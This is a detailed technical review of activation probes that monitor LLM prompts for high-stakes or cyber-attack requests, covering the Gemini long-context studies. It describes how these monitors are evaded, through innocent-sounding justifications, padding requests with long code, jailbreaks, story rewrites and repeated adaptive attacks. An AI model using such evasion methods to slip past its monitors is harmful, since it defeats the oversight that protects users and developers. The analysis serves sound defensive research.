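The researchers wrote about 100 difficult prompts by hand to look for weaknesses in the attention probe. In one, a person who had collected a food delivery through the emergency exit asked whether that was very wrong. The probe classified this prompt as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers deleted the word "emergency". This is consistent with the training data. Even after filtering, a classifier that uses only which words a text contains, and not their order, gets 88.9% of the training examples right, and "emergency" is among the words it relies on most.

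Jokes sometimes lowered the scores of other prompts that should have scored high. So did respectable language, as in a prompt that argued for "responsible money laundering". Another prompt asked for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona, then for instructions for harassing people in the street. The harmless first half lowered the score even though the prompt was only one sentence long.

One of the researchers' visualisations shows how attention pooling can go wrong. In a text about a jammer, a device that blocks radio signals, "jammer" had a high token score. But the probe gave most of its weight to the lower-scoring words "research" and "purposes", and classified the text as low-stakes. Softmax pooling would have given "jammer" the largest weight. Being able to discount a high-scoring word helps with emergency exits, but an attacker can exploit this by adding an innocent-sounding reason.

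These examples show that the failures exist but not how common they are, because the researchers chose prompts they expected to be hard. In later work, Blandfort and Graham (2025), in *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, had language models write texts meant to mislead the probe, using its feedback, and the strongest model soon succeeded in most of its attempts.

### A much larger drop on a smaller model

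The October 2026 study reused the synthetic training data and the Anthropic-HH test set with Llama-3.1-8B. It compared last-token, mean and attention pooling. For last-token and mean pooling, it tested weights from both logistic regression and mass-mean, a method that subtracts the average activation of low-stakes texts from that of high-stakes texts.

| Probe | AUROC, synthetic | AUROC, Anthropic-HH | Detected at 1% false positives, synthetic | Detected at 1% false positives, Anthropic-HH |
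|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, logistic regression | 0.993 | 0.774 | 86% | 5.1% |
| Attention | 0.996 | 0.755 | 94% | 7.3% |
| Mean, mass-mean | 0.962 | 0.737 | 40% | 2.3% |
| Last token, mass-mean | 0.885 | 0.687 | 31% | 2.5% |
| Last token, logistic regression | 0.968 | 0.686 | 68% | 5.5% |

Last-token pooling again had the lowest AUROC. Mean pooling scored slightly higher than attention, which fits the earlier finding that it needs less data, since these probes had 3,000 training examples. But at the 1% false-positive rate, the attention probe detected more than the mean probe, and the last-token probe with logistic regression matched the mean probe. Only about 15 low-stakes conversations set the threshold at that rate, so small differences in the last column mean little.

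Detection by the attention probe fell from 94% to 7%, a drop much larger than any difference between pooling rules. McKenzie and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.95 for their 70B probes on Anthropic-HH, and the October study reports about 0.96 for their attention probe. But both attention probes scored above 0.99 on synthetic text, so a test on familiar data would not have distinguished them.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* calls model size the most plausible reason for the gap, citing the McKenzie team's test of smaller models. But that test suggests that size explains only a small part of it. The team's attention probe averaged 0.887 over the six datasets on the same Llama-3.1-8B, against 0.916 on the 70B model, a total drop of 0.174 across the six. If size explained the whole fall from 0.95 to 0.755 on Anthropic-HH, that dataset alone would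 account for a drop of 0.195. The 8B model would then have to score higher than the 70B model on the other five combined, which is possible but unlikely.

Blandfort and Graham repeated the McKenzie procedure, which Blandfort had helped develop, and got a mean AUROC of 0.91 on Llama-3.3-70B and 0.85 on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Using a small model can evidently lower the mean AUROC by more than 0.03, depending on the model. The 0.85 is an average over six datasets, though, and some of them are harder for these probes than Anthropic-HH.

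The two pipelines differ in several other ways that could matter:

- The October study used fewer than half as many training examples.
- It stored the model's weights at reduced precision, 8 bits each, which usually changes activations only slightly.
- It chose its layer, 20 of 32, by how well a mass-mean probe did on the training data, and that layer may not be the best one for an attention probe on unfamiliar text.
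- Its attention probe trained for a fixed 200 steps, whereas McKenzie and colleagues trained in small batches and stopped once the results no longer improved.
- It left out the chat template's tokens, the markers that show where each turn begins and ends.

The last difference concerns template tokens, which made up 53% of a typical training text. The October study removed them because they are identical in every text and dilute the average. Their activations still vary from text to text, though. An end-of-turn marker comes after everything else in the turn and, like the last token of Anthropic's suffix, is always the same token, so its activation may summarize the turn more cleanly than the activations of ordinary words do. Removing the markers may have discarded some of the most useful positions.

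No experiment has yet separated these causes. The October study proposes running its pipeline on a 70B model. It would take less compute to measure the score of McKenzie and colleagues' 8B probe on Anthropic-HH alone, using their released code and data. If that score is around 0.9, most of the gap comes from the pipeline rather than model size.

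## Gemini's cyber-attack probes: why training on short prompts fails on long inputs

The longest texts in the high-stakes study have about 4,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough for several complete software projects. In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study of how well probes on this model work on prompts that long. Their findings informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini's traffic.

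The probes look for requests for help with cyberattacks and, like those in Anthropic's bioweapon study, read only the prompt.

Existing probe designs failed on long prompts. Mean and attention pooling missed most of the attacks, while the EMA probe caught nearly all of them but also flagged many harmless prompts. The MultiMax probe, the researchers' first attempt at a fix, also flagged many harmless prompts.

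### Training on short prompts, testing on long ones

Kramár and colleagues list a small training set of 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. They say they also trained the probes on hard negatives, but they don't list these separately. The test covers nine kinds of prompt, only five of which appear in the training set.

| Kind of prompt | Used in training | Used to set the threshold | Used in the test |
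|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless, short | yes | yes | yes |
| Hard negatives, short | yes | no | yes |
| Hard negatives, multi-turn | yes | no | yes |
| Ordinary harmless, long | no | no | yes |
| Attacks, short | yes | yes | yes |
| Attacks, multi-turn | yes | no | yes |
| Attacks, long | no | no | yes |
| Attacks with known jailbreaks | no | no | yes |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | no | no | yes |

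No prompt appears in more than one split. The ordinary harmless prompts are random traffic from one Google product for training and from another for validation and testing.

To build a long harmless prompt, the researchers started with a coding question from the short test set. They asked Gemini to recall related repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, and kept those whose licences allow reuse. They added this code before or after the question until the prompt was close to the limit of 1,040,000 tokens. They built the long attacks in a similar way, starting with harmful requests.

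A probe can't separate the two kinds of long prompt just by detecting code, because both consist mostly of code. But the repositories relate to the request, so a request for ransomware may come with security tools that look suspicious themselves. That could make the long attacks easier to catch than the same requests buried in unrelated code. The test also has no long hard negatives, such as a security engineer's request to audit an entire codebase, and false-positive rates on those would probably be higher.

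The researchers left long prompts out of training mainly because the activations would take too much memory. They trained their probes on all the activations at once, which is easy with 3,000 short prompts but impossible with 1,000 prompts of 900,000 tokens each. If Gemini's activation vectors were as long as Llama's and each number took two bytes, a single layer's activations for one such prompt would fill about 15 gigabytes.

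### MultiMax, and changing the pooling after training

A MultiMax probe keeps the MLP and the several scoring heads of the Gemini attention probe but drops the attention weights. Each head contributes its highest token score, and the probe adds these up:

$$z = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_j \,(v_h \cdot y_j)$$

Suppose a probe has two heads, one that responds to malicious tools and one that responds to requests to make something. In "Write ransomware for me please", the first head's highest score is 4, for "ransomware", and the second's is 3, for "Write", so $z$ is 7. In "My laptop has ransomware, help", the first head's highest score is still 4, but the second's is 0, so $z$ is 4. A threshold of 5 on $z$ separates the two prompts, whereas a single head that scored only "ransomware" would give both the same score. Heads in a real probe may not have such clear meanings.

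A probe can use one pooling rule in training and a different one afterwards, as Anthropic's EMA probe does. Kramár and colleagues test another such probe, which they trained with attention pooling and then switched to MultiMax. They also trained two probes with MultiMax from the start, one of them with 20 heads instead of the usual 10.

| Probe | Pooling in training | Pooling in the test | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
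|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear | mean | mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | attention | attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| EMA | mean | highest running average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| MultiMax | MultiMax | MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Attention-trained MultiMax | attention | MultiMax | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | MultiMax | MultiMax | 0.0% | 82.14% |

Results on short prompts gave little indication of the failure on long inputs. The attention probe missed 9.98% of short attacks and the first MultiMax probe missed 15.31%, while both flagged 0.3% of ordinary short harmless prompts. A developer with only these figures would have chosen the attention probe.

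For comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.06% of the long attacks when prompted to act as the classifier, and it flagged 0.7% of the long harmless prompts. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 55.41% of the attacks, so long inputs are a problem for some language models too.

The attention probe flagged none of the long harmless prompts and missed most of the long attacks. But when Kramár and colleagues introduce MultiMax, they write that the attention probe suffers from "overtriggering on long contexts", which would mean false alarms. "Overtriggering" is probably a slip, because the same passage says MultiMax prevents dilution, which is the right remedy for misses.

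The miss rates are also less precise than their two decimal places imply. The paper lists 1,718 long attacks for testing, but according to an appendix, only 436 long attacks remained in total after the researchers removed those that overlapped with the training data. The percentages in the table fit neither number. They fit 231 prompts, of which the mean probe would have missed 229, the attention probe 203 and the EMA probe 4.

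With 231 prompts, the attention probe's miss rate has a margin of error of about ±4 percentage points, and a probe that missed none could still have a true miss rate of 1.6%. The EMA and MultiMax probes missed between zero and four prompts each, which is too close to rank them on this measure. If each harmful request appears in all three positions (before the code, after it and just before the last repository), there are only 77 different requests and the margins are wider. The attention probe missed more than 200 prompts, so the large gap between it and the other probes remains clear. The false-positive rates are consistent with the 812 long harmless prompts that the paper lists, and their margins are about 2 to 3 points for the EMA and MultiMax probes.

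### How attention gets diluted

On short prompts, attention pooling avoids the dilution that weakens a plain mean. But attention weights must add up to 1, so each additional token slightly reduces the weight on the request.

Suppose a request has $k$ tokens whose attention scores, $q \cdot y_j$, are all higher by $d$ than those of the $m$ other tokens. The request's share of the weight is

$$w = \frac{k e^{d}}{k e^{d} + m}$$

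With $k = 50$ and $d = 4$, each token of the request counts as much as $e^4 \approx 55$ other tokens, so the whole request counts as much as 2,730 of them. The last column of the next table assumes that the request's tokens score +4 and all others −1, as in the earlier examples.

| Other tokens | Request's share under mean pooling | Request's share under attention pooling | Attention probe's score |
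|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 73% | +2.66 |
| 10,000 | 0.50% | 21% | +0.07 |
| 100,000 | 0.05% | 2.7% | −0.87 |
| 900,000 | 0.006% | 0.3% | −0.98 |

At 900,000 tokens, attention still gives the request about 54 times as much weight as the mean does, but that weight is very small because the mean gives the request almost none. The request would keep its 73% share only if its attention scores were 10.8 higher than the other tokens' scores, instead of 4 higher.

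Short training prompts are unlikely to teach a probe such a large lead. Among 100 other tokens, a lead of 4 already gives a token 96% of the attention weight, so increasing the lead would hardly reduce the training loss. The researchers also used weight decay, which pulls learned weights towards zero and so discourages extreme attention scores.

The example favors the attention probe because it gives all the other tokens the same attention score. In real code, some identifiers and comments will get high scores by accident, and the exponential magnifies their weight. If the other tokens' scores varied around that score in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, each token would count for 7.4 times as much on average, and the request's share would drop from 0.3% to 0.04%.

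When the mean probe missed attacks in long prompts, most of the evidence must have survived in individual tokens and disappeared in the averaging. Long prompts might also have changed the activations themselves, so that the probe could no longer detect a harmful request, but the EMA probe's results suggest this wasn't the main cause. Like the mean probe, it is a linear probe trained with mean pooling, yet it missed 4 long attacks while the mean probe missed 229. Its false alarms can't explain the difference, since flagging prompts at random at that rate would catch only 13.55% of the attacks. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers trained each design 100 times and chose the run with the lowest validation error, so the two probes may have different weights.

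The attention probe caught 28 of the 231 long attacks. The requests in these attacks may have been longer or had unusually high attention scores. The paper reports only the combined rate for all request positions. A breakdown by position would help explain the result, because tokens after the code can carry information from all of it, unlike tokens before it.

### How false alarms accumulate

Taking a maximum removes dilution, but every additional token is another chance of a false alarm. If each token has an independent chance $p$ of setting off a false alarm, the chance of at least one in $n$ tokens is

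$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

At $p$ = one in a million, this gives a false-positive rate of 0.1% for a 1,000-token prompt and 59% for a 900,000-token prompt. To keep the rate at 1% for the longer prompt, the probe could raise at most one false alarm in about 90 million tokens.

Researchers can't tell from short validation prompts how often a probe will raise false alarms on long ones. They list 8,283 ordinary harmless prompts for validation. If these average 1,000 tokens, the whole set contains about as much text as nine of the long test prompts, so a false alarm that occurs once in every 20 long prompts might never appear in it.

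The simple formula exaggerates how much the false-positive rate grows with length, because real tokens are not independent. If short prompts have 1,000 tokens, the first MultiMax probe's false-positive rate of 0.3% would mean three false alarms per million tokens. The formula then predicts that the probe would flag 93% of prompts with 900,000 tokens, but it flagged only 7.76%. Code is repetitive, so if a function name doesn't set off the probe the first time, it probably won't the next hundred times either. False alarms may also cluster in a few unusual prompts.

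Another weakness of MultiMax is that its heads can take their highest scores from unrelated parts of the input. In the two-head example, a comment in one file of a harmless repository might mention ransomware and score 4, while the instruction "Write" in another file 400,000 tokens away scores 3. The total is $z = 7$, the same as for the real request. In a short prompt, the two words would be more likely to be related.

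More heads could make this worse. If token scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest score would typically be 3.2 standard deviations above the average among 1,000 tokens and 4.8 among 900,000. The increase is 1.6 for one head, but 16 for the sum of ten heads and 32 for the sum of twenty, while the threshold set on short prompts stays the same. This fits the jump from 7.76% to 82.14% when the researchers doubled the number of heads. But MultiMax results vary a great deal between training runs, so one selected run of each kind is weak evidence about the effect of the number of heads.

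Changing the pooling after training probably explains the 43.97% for the attention-trained probe. During training, a token with a tiny attention weight could have any score $v_h \cdot y_j$ without affecting the result, so training did not push that score down. MultiMax removes the attention weights, so those scores count in full. In the high-stakes study's text about a radio jammer, switching to a maximum would have made the neglected word "jammer" decisive.

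Training with MultiMax avoids this, because it pushes down the highest score in every harmless training prompt that the probe gets wrong. The MultiMax-trained probe also did better on short text, flagging 4.70% of short hard negatives, compared with 17.45% for the attention-trained one. However, it learned to control the highest scores only in short prompts, and the 20-head version shows how badly that can carry over to long ones.

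The EMA probe's 13.55% may partly reflect how it was trained. The researchers tuned their training settings for much larger probes and found in a separate test that these settings hurt linear probes. On a dozen text-classification tasks with Gemma 2, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for logistic regression in earlier work. Better training would not prevent dilution in a mean probe, but it might reduce an EMA probe's false alarms.

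### One threshold for every length

The false alarms could mean that the probe scores long harmless prompts as high as long attacks, or only that a threshold set on short prompts is too low for long ones.

An appendix by Kramár and colleagues helps distinguish these cases by repeating the comparison with a lower penalty for missed attacks, which leads to stricter thresholds. In the main results, one more percentage point of false alarms on validation data is acceptable if the probe catches at least 10 points more attacks. In the appendix, it must catch at least 50 points more.

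| Probe | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMA | 13.55% → 4.19% | 1.73% → 4.76% | 11.37% → 18.10% |
| MultiMax | 7.76% → 3.33% | 0.4% → 3.90% | 15.31% → 16.71% |
| Attention-trained MultiMax | 43.97% → 3.82% | 0.0% → 2.16% | 8.35% → 24.13% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 82.14% → 23.40% | 0.0% → 0.87% | 9.51% → 18.33% |

The attention-trained MultiMax probe shows the largest relative improvement. Its false-positive rate on long prompts fell by more than 90%, and it still caught about 98% of the long attacks. Evidently, its scores separated long attacks from harmless long prompts well, and the first threshold was far too low for long prompts. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers also choose the training run by validation error, so a new penalty can change which run they choose.

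At the stricter threshold, the same probe now misses almost a quarter of attacks in short prompts. A developer could instead use a higher threshold only for longer prompts. This would require some long harmless prompts for calibration, but no training on them. The paper already lists 202 such prompts for validation, and the main comparison doesn't use them to set thresholds. However, an attacker could add code to a borderline request to get the more lenient threshold.

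A lower threshold on long prompts would probably fail for the attention probe, as it would for a mean probe. In the worked example, the request raises the score of a 900,000-token prompt by only 0.015.

### Why a probe that misses most long attacks scores 3.53%

Kramár and colleagues rank all their classifiers by a single weighted error. The attention probe misses seven out of eight long attacks, yet its weighted error is 3.53%, which is lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's and that of every other probe in the table of long-input results.

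The stated weights are the ones the researchers use to set the threshold. The published totals follow if the error rates are first averaged within each of the three weighted categories:

$$E = \frac{5M + 2H + 50F}{57}$$

Here $M$ is the average miss rate over the five sets of attacks. $H$ and $F$ are average false-positive rates, $H$ over the two sets of hard negatives and $F$ over the two sets of ordinary harmless prompts. For the attention probe, $M$ is 35.9%, $H$ is 6.7% and $F$ is about 0.16%, which gives the published 3.53%.

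The paper's formula instead applies the stated weight to each dataset separately, so the five sets of attacks would have a combined weight of 25 rather than 5. The published totals match that formula only with weights of 2, 2 and 50, and the discrepancy changes the ranking.

| Probe | Published error | Error if every dataset had its stated weight |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 3.53% | 7.3% |
| MultiMax | 5.35% | 7.0% |
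| Mean linear | 6.18% | 12.3% |
| EMA | 8.63% | 8.5% |

Under the formula as written, the MultiMax probe is slightly ahead of the attention probe, and the EMA probe moves well ahead of the mean. The thresholds stay the same, because the validation data contains only one set of attacks and one set of harmless prompts, and both readings of the formula give the same trade-off between them.

In the published totals, the error rate on long attacks has a weight of 1/57, and the error rate on long harmless prompts has a weight of 25/57. The attention probe misses 87.88% of long attacks, but this adds only 1.54 points to its total. The MultiMax probe flags 7.76% of long harmless prompts, which adds 3.40 points to its total, more than twice as much.

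The researchers weight false alarms heavily because attacks are very rare in real traffic. They first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the probes were missing so many. Under the first weighting, the attention probe had a lower weighted error than Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.94% against 1.32%), even though it missed 92.21% of long attacks.

Because attacks are rare, it makes sense to penalise false alarms, but that doesn't justify averaging results on long attacks with results on other kinds. Attackers can choose how long their prompts are. If adding public code to a request gets it past the monitor seven times out of eight, the miss rate on long prompts matters more to the developer than the average over five sets. Padding does have drawbacks for the attacker, who must pay for a million tokens and may get a worse answer. The paper doesn't report how often Gemini gave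 harmful answers to these long prompts.

The choice of training run had a similar problem. The validation data contained no long prompts, so the researchers could not favour runs that caught more long attacks. Of the 100 attention probes, the best on the test data had a weighted error of 1.8%, about half that of the run they selected. Missing 88% of long attacks would alone add 1.5 percentage points of error, so the better run almost certainly caught many more of them.

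The weighting also makes it hard for a fix to lower the total error. A probe that matched the attention probe on all other inputs and caught every long attack would have a lower total error only if it flagged fewer than 3.5% of long harmless prompts. At the thresholds used for the main results, the EMA probe and all three MultiMax probes flagged at least twice that share.

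## Gemini's cyber-attack probes: the redesigned architectures

Kramár and colleagues report several probes that caught most of the long attacks while flagging fewer than 2% of long harmless prompts. They designed one by hand, found another with an automated search, and got a third by training the ordinary attention probe on long inputs.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Short harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error |
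|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, short training | 87.88% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 0.3% | 3.53% |
| Rolling attention | 3.03% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 0.7% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve | 4.76% | 1.72% | 9.74% | 0.1% | 2.53% |
| Attention, long training | 1.34% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 0.6% | 2.38% |

### Attention within ten tokens

The rolling attention probe combines attention pooling with a rule that McKenzie and colleagues tested, which takes the maximum of rolling means. Their rule averages 40 tokens at a time with equal weights, while the new probe averages ten with learned weights.

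1. Pass each token's activation through a small MLP to get $y_j$.
2. For each of ten heads, compute a value $v_h \cdot y_j$ and an attention score $q_h \cdot y_j$.
3. In every run of ten consecutive tokens, average the values, using weights that depend on the attention scores and add up to 1 within that run.
4. Keep each head's highest average.
5. Add up the ten results.

As one formula:

$$z = \sum_{h=1}^{10} \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q_h \cdot y_j}\,(v_h \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q_h \cdot y_j}}$$

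The paper gives the formula for a single head. The final sum follows from its description of the pipeline, in which nearly all the probes add up their heads.

This design prevents dilution because at most ten tokens share the weights. In the earlier example, a 50-token request scores +4 per token and the surrounding code scores −1. Any window inside the request averages +4, whether the prompt has 1,000 other tokens or 900,000.

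The window only partly protects against false alarms. If one stray token scores +4 and its nine neighbours each score −1, a MultiMax head always returns 4, but the window's result depends on the stray token's attention score.

| Stray token's attention score, relative to its neighbours | Its share of the weight | Window's average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 lower | 0.2% | −0.99 |
| equal | 10% | −0.50 |
| 4 higher | 86% | +3.29 |

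A single token can therefore still cause a false alarm, but only if its value and attention score are both high. Chance alarms could accumulate across the nearly one million windows in a million-token prompt, but the probe flagged only 10 of the 812 long harmless prompts (1.23%). A version with 20 heads flagged 8 (0.99%), whereas doubling the heads of the MultiMax probe had raised its false-alarm rate from 7.76% to 82.14%.

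Part of the benefit seems to come from training with windows. The researchers also switched a probe trained with rolling attention to MultiMax pooling for the test. With the earlier results, this gives three ten-head probes that use the same pooling at test time.

| Pooling in training | Pooling in the test | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention over the whole prompt | MultiMax | 0.0% | 43.97% |
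| MultiMax | MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Rolling attention | MultiMax | 1.73% | 1.85% |

A likely reason is that training corrects more token values when the probe uses windows. The weights in each window must add up to 1, so even ten uninformative tokens affect the result, and training has to keep their values low. The evidence is weak because each row comes from one selected training run, and results with MultiMax pooling vary widely between runs.

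Later papers compare against both designs. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* calls the rolling attention probe "RMAttn", and *Speculative Probing* (2026) uses MultiMax as a "production-style" baseline. But Kramár and colleagues chose rolling attention for their further experiments, and their paper doesn't identify which design Google deployed.

### A probe from an automated search

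AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system for improving programs. It keeps a population of candidate programs, has a language model modify some of the better ones, and scores the results with a user-supplied evaluation (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). Kramár and colleagues started it with a simple attention probe, and it generated and tested about 2,500 designs.

Early in the run, the search arrived at MultiMax by itself, with one addition: learned weights for the heads instead of a plain sum. The best design from the end of the run goes further. It rescales each activation, passes it through an MLP, and computes a gated score for each token and head:

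$$u_{h,j} = (p_h \cdot y_j)\,\ln\!\left(1 + e^{\,g_h \cdot y_j}\right)$$

The first factor is an ordinary score. The second, the gate, is always positive. It is close to zero when $g_h \cdot y_j$ is very negative and about equal to $g_h \cdot y_j$ when that is large. For a token with a score of 4, the product is 12.2 when $g_h \cdot y_j$ is 3 and 0.19 when it is −3.

Like an attention weight, the gate lets the probe discount a high-scoring token. But the gate depends only on that token, so adding a million other tokens doesn't shrink it.

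The probe then takes both the highest and the lowest gated score for each head and combines them with learned weights $a_h$ and $c_h$:

$$z = \sum_h \left( a_h \max_j u_{h,j} - c_h \min_j u_{h,j} \right)$$

The minimum lets one strongly negative token influence the result, whereas a maximum would ignore it. For example, a mention of coursework might count as evidence of a harmless purpose. Using both could also reduce the effect of prompt length, because the highest and lowest scores both become more extreme as a prompt grows, and with suitable weights these changes would partly cancel. However, an attacker might be able to lower the score with a single innocent phrase. The paper doesn't report the learned weights, so these effects are only possibilities.

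Training also includes two penalties. One pulls weights towards zero, and the other discourages heads from learning the same direction.

Although no candidate was trained on long prompts, the search used some to score candidates. This weakens the claim that the AlphaEvolve probe generalises from short inputs to long ones, because the search selected the probe partly for its performance on long inputs. According to the paper's main text, the search objective left out false alarms on long prompts, but an appendix gives them a weight of 40.

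Kramár and colleagues doubt that this contaminated their results much, since the design also did well on a different model and different data. Those tests can't show whether it did, because they contain no shift to long inputs. The hand-made rolling attention probe may also have benefited from long test data, in a way that is harder to trace, because the researchers designed it after studying MultiMax, whose strengths and weaknesses showed up on long prompts.

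Noise also complicates such a search, because among 2,500 candidates a lucky training run can make a design look better than it is. The researchers trained each candidate several times to limit this. Even so, they say the search closed about half of the gap between the attention probe and a perfect one, while the fall from 3.53% to 2.53% in the main results closes only 28% of it. They acknowledge that the final gains are smaller than the search suggested.

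### Training attention on long prompts

The attention probe trained on long prompts has the lowest weighted error of any probe in the study. It misses 1.34% of long attacks, compared with 87.88% when trained on short prompts, so attention pooling can handle long inputs. The probe evidently learns the large lead in attention scores from long prompts but not from short ones.

Training this probe cost 22 times as much. The team had to load the activations in batches, mix short and long examples evenly, and write a custom data pipeline. These optimisations raised the utilisation of Google's AI chips about fivefold.

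The 22-fold increase matters more to developers who train probes often. The paper gives no absolute figure, but if the original amount is small, the increase may be acceptable for a probe that guards a major product and needs training once per model. It would be a serious obstacle to testing 2,500 designs. The two remedies could also be combined, but the study doesn't include a rolling attention probe trained on long prompts.

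The 2.38% may not be strictly comparable with the other totals. A different team member evaluated this probe, and several of its error rates don't fit the numbers of test prompts that the other probes' rates imply. For example, the other probes' miss rates on long attacks fit 231 prompts, but no whole number of misses out of 231 gives this probe's 1.34%.

### How firm the ranking is

Kramár and colleagues tested how much the ranking depends on lucky training runs. They repeatedly resampled each design's 100 runs, picked the run with the lowest validation error each time, and compared the test errors of two designs. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the redesigned probe had the lower test error.

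| Redesigned probe | Against mean linear | Against EMA | Against attention | Against MultiMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling attention | 100% | 100% | over 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| Rolling attention with MultiMax pooling | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 91% | over 99% |
| AlphaEvolve | 100% | 100% | over 96% | over 99% |

The three probes in the table are clearly better than the older designs on this measure, though 91% is below the usual 95% standard. They are nearly tied with each other, with rolling attention beating AlphaEvolve in 51% of comparisons and its own MultiMax-pooling variant in 48%. The researchers chose rolling attention despite its slightly higher error (2.64%, against 2.50% for the variant) because the variant's results were much more uncertain. The comparison leaves out the attention probe trained on long prompts.

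Resampling training runs also doesn't cover the uncertainty from a limited test set, which is considerable. For the rolling attention probe, the false-positive rate of 1.23% on long prompts has a margin of about 0.76 percentage points. That rate has a weight of 25/57 in the total, so it alone makes the total uncertain by about 0.33 points, which is more than the 0.26-point gap between 2.64% and 2.38%. Testing the probes on the same prompts somewhat reduces the uncertainty of the difference, but ranking the probes within this group would need more data.

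The paper also says that rolling attention with MultiMax pooling outperforms all the prompted language models, but the total errors it reports for Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.04%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%) contradict this.

### Jailbreaks, multi-turn attacks and hard negatives

Long prompts are only one of the shifts in the test. On the others, the redesign helped much less.

| Classifier | Hard negatives flagged, short | Hard negatives flagged, multi-turn | Multi-turn attacks missed | Existing jailbreaks missed | Story rewrites missed |
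|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling attention | 6.71% | 11.48% | 26.25% | 2.41% | 42.46% |
| Rolling attention with MultiMax pooling | 12.75% | 11.48% | 22.01% | 3.58% | 22.97% |
| AlphaEvolve, final | 5.37% | 6.56% | 32.05% | 11.28% | 27.61% |
| AlphaEvolve, early | 8.05% | 1.64% | 33.20% | 42.28% | 28.07% |
| Attention, short training | 10.07% | 3.28% | 35.91% | 2.40% | 43.39% |
| Attention, long training | 7.04% | 4.92% | 29.34% | 3.33% | 35.50% |
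| EMA | 16.78% | 75.41% | 5.41% | 2.95% | 14.15% |
| Attention-trained MultiMax | 17.45% | 70.49% | 2.70% | 0.8% | 3.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 14.09% | 19.67% | 13.51% | 8.74% | 20.65% |

The attention-trained MultiMax probe has the lowest miss rate in all three attack columns, but it also flags 70% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The EMA probe has the same problem. Both give high scores to almost anything about hacking, so they catch attacks in any form but are unusable alone. Among the probes with a total error below 3%, four designs each have the best result in at least one of the five columns.

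Rolling attention's windows barely changed the miss rates on existing jailbreaks and story rewrites compared with plain attention. Rolling attention missed fewer multi-turn attacks but flagged more harmless multi-turn conversations. Apart from its effect on long inputs, the new pooling mostly replaced one kind of error with another.

**Existing jailbreaks.** The researchers applied a list of published jailbreaks to the harmful requests in the short test set. Rolling attention missed 8.58% of the original requests but only 2.41% of the jailbroken ones, and plain attention shows the same pattern. The added text probably makes a request look more suspicious to these probes. If so, they might also flag harmless requests that contain such text, but the test includes no such prompts.

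Both AlphaEvolve probes did worse on jailbroken requests than on plain ones, and the early version's miss rate rose from 9.28% to 42.28%. The search objective didn't include jailbreaks, so the 2,500 rounds of selection did not favour designs that handle them.

**Story rewrites.** For their adaptive red teaming, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each attack as part of a story. An automated judge then checked that Gemini's answer was still harmful by comparing it with the answer a Gemini model without safety training gave to the original request. The rolling attention probe missed 42.46% of these rewrites.

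With MultiMax pooling, the miss rate was 22.97%. A story can spread the evidence of intent over many sentences, so a single telling word may be surrounded by ten harmless ones. MultiMax counts that word in full and lets different heads select words from different sentences. This also causes more false alarms, nearly doubling the rate on short hard negatives from 6.71% to 12.75%.

Despite the name, each rewrite is a single attempt, with no feedback from the probe under test. The researchers had first built an attacker that got up to ten turns and learned after each one whether it had got past the monitor and obtained a harmful answer. It did no better than repeating the first turn ten times. That isn't reassuring, because repetition works well. After AlphaEvolve had improved the attacker's instructions, one attempt succeeded 26% of the time. If every request had that same chance, ten independent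 attempts would succeed at least once in

$$1 - (1 - 0.26)^{10} \approx 95\%$$

of cases. Requests differ in difficulty, so the true figure would be lower, but still far above 26%. The researchers say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

Rolling attention missed fewer multi-turn attacks than plain attention did, even though its ten-token window can't span several turns of conversation. The activations in a late turn can carry information from earlier ones. The test attacks also become explicitly malicious by the end, so a probe can catch many of them from the final request alone. Attacks in which every message looks innocent would be a harder test. The training data contains only 41 multi-turn attacks, and adding more might improve detection more than another pooling rule would.

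**Hard negatives.** In most cases, the probes flagged fewer short hard negatives than Gemini 2.5 Flash did, probably because they had trained on such prompts while Flash had only instructions. These rates are imprecise because the test sets appear to be small. The percentages are consistent with 149 short prompts and 61 conversations. The 11.48% for rolling attention would be 7 conversations, with a margin of about 8 percentage points either way. At a rate near 7 to 11%, the probe would still regularly stop security professionals if a flag led straight to a refusal.

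The later paper *Latent Undertow* (2026) tested how typing errors, a shift that involves no attacker, affect probes that use the pooling rules from the Gemini work. Pooling over many tokens kept the loss to 0.5 percentage points or less when the typos were in one place, but attention and maximum pooling still lost about 3.8 points when the typos were spread through the text. A pooling rule can compensate for a few damaged token scores only if enough of the others are undamaged.

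### When misses count for less

The ranking changes under the researchers' original weighting, which gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5 and so led to stricter thresholds.

| Classifier | Error with misses weighted 5 | Error with misses weighted 1 | Story rewrites missed, weight 5 → weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 1.32% | 20.65% → 20.65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 0.94% | 33.87% → 33.87% |
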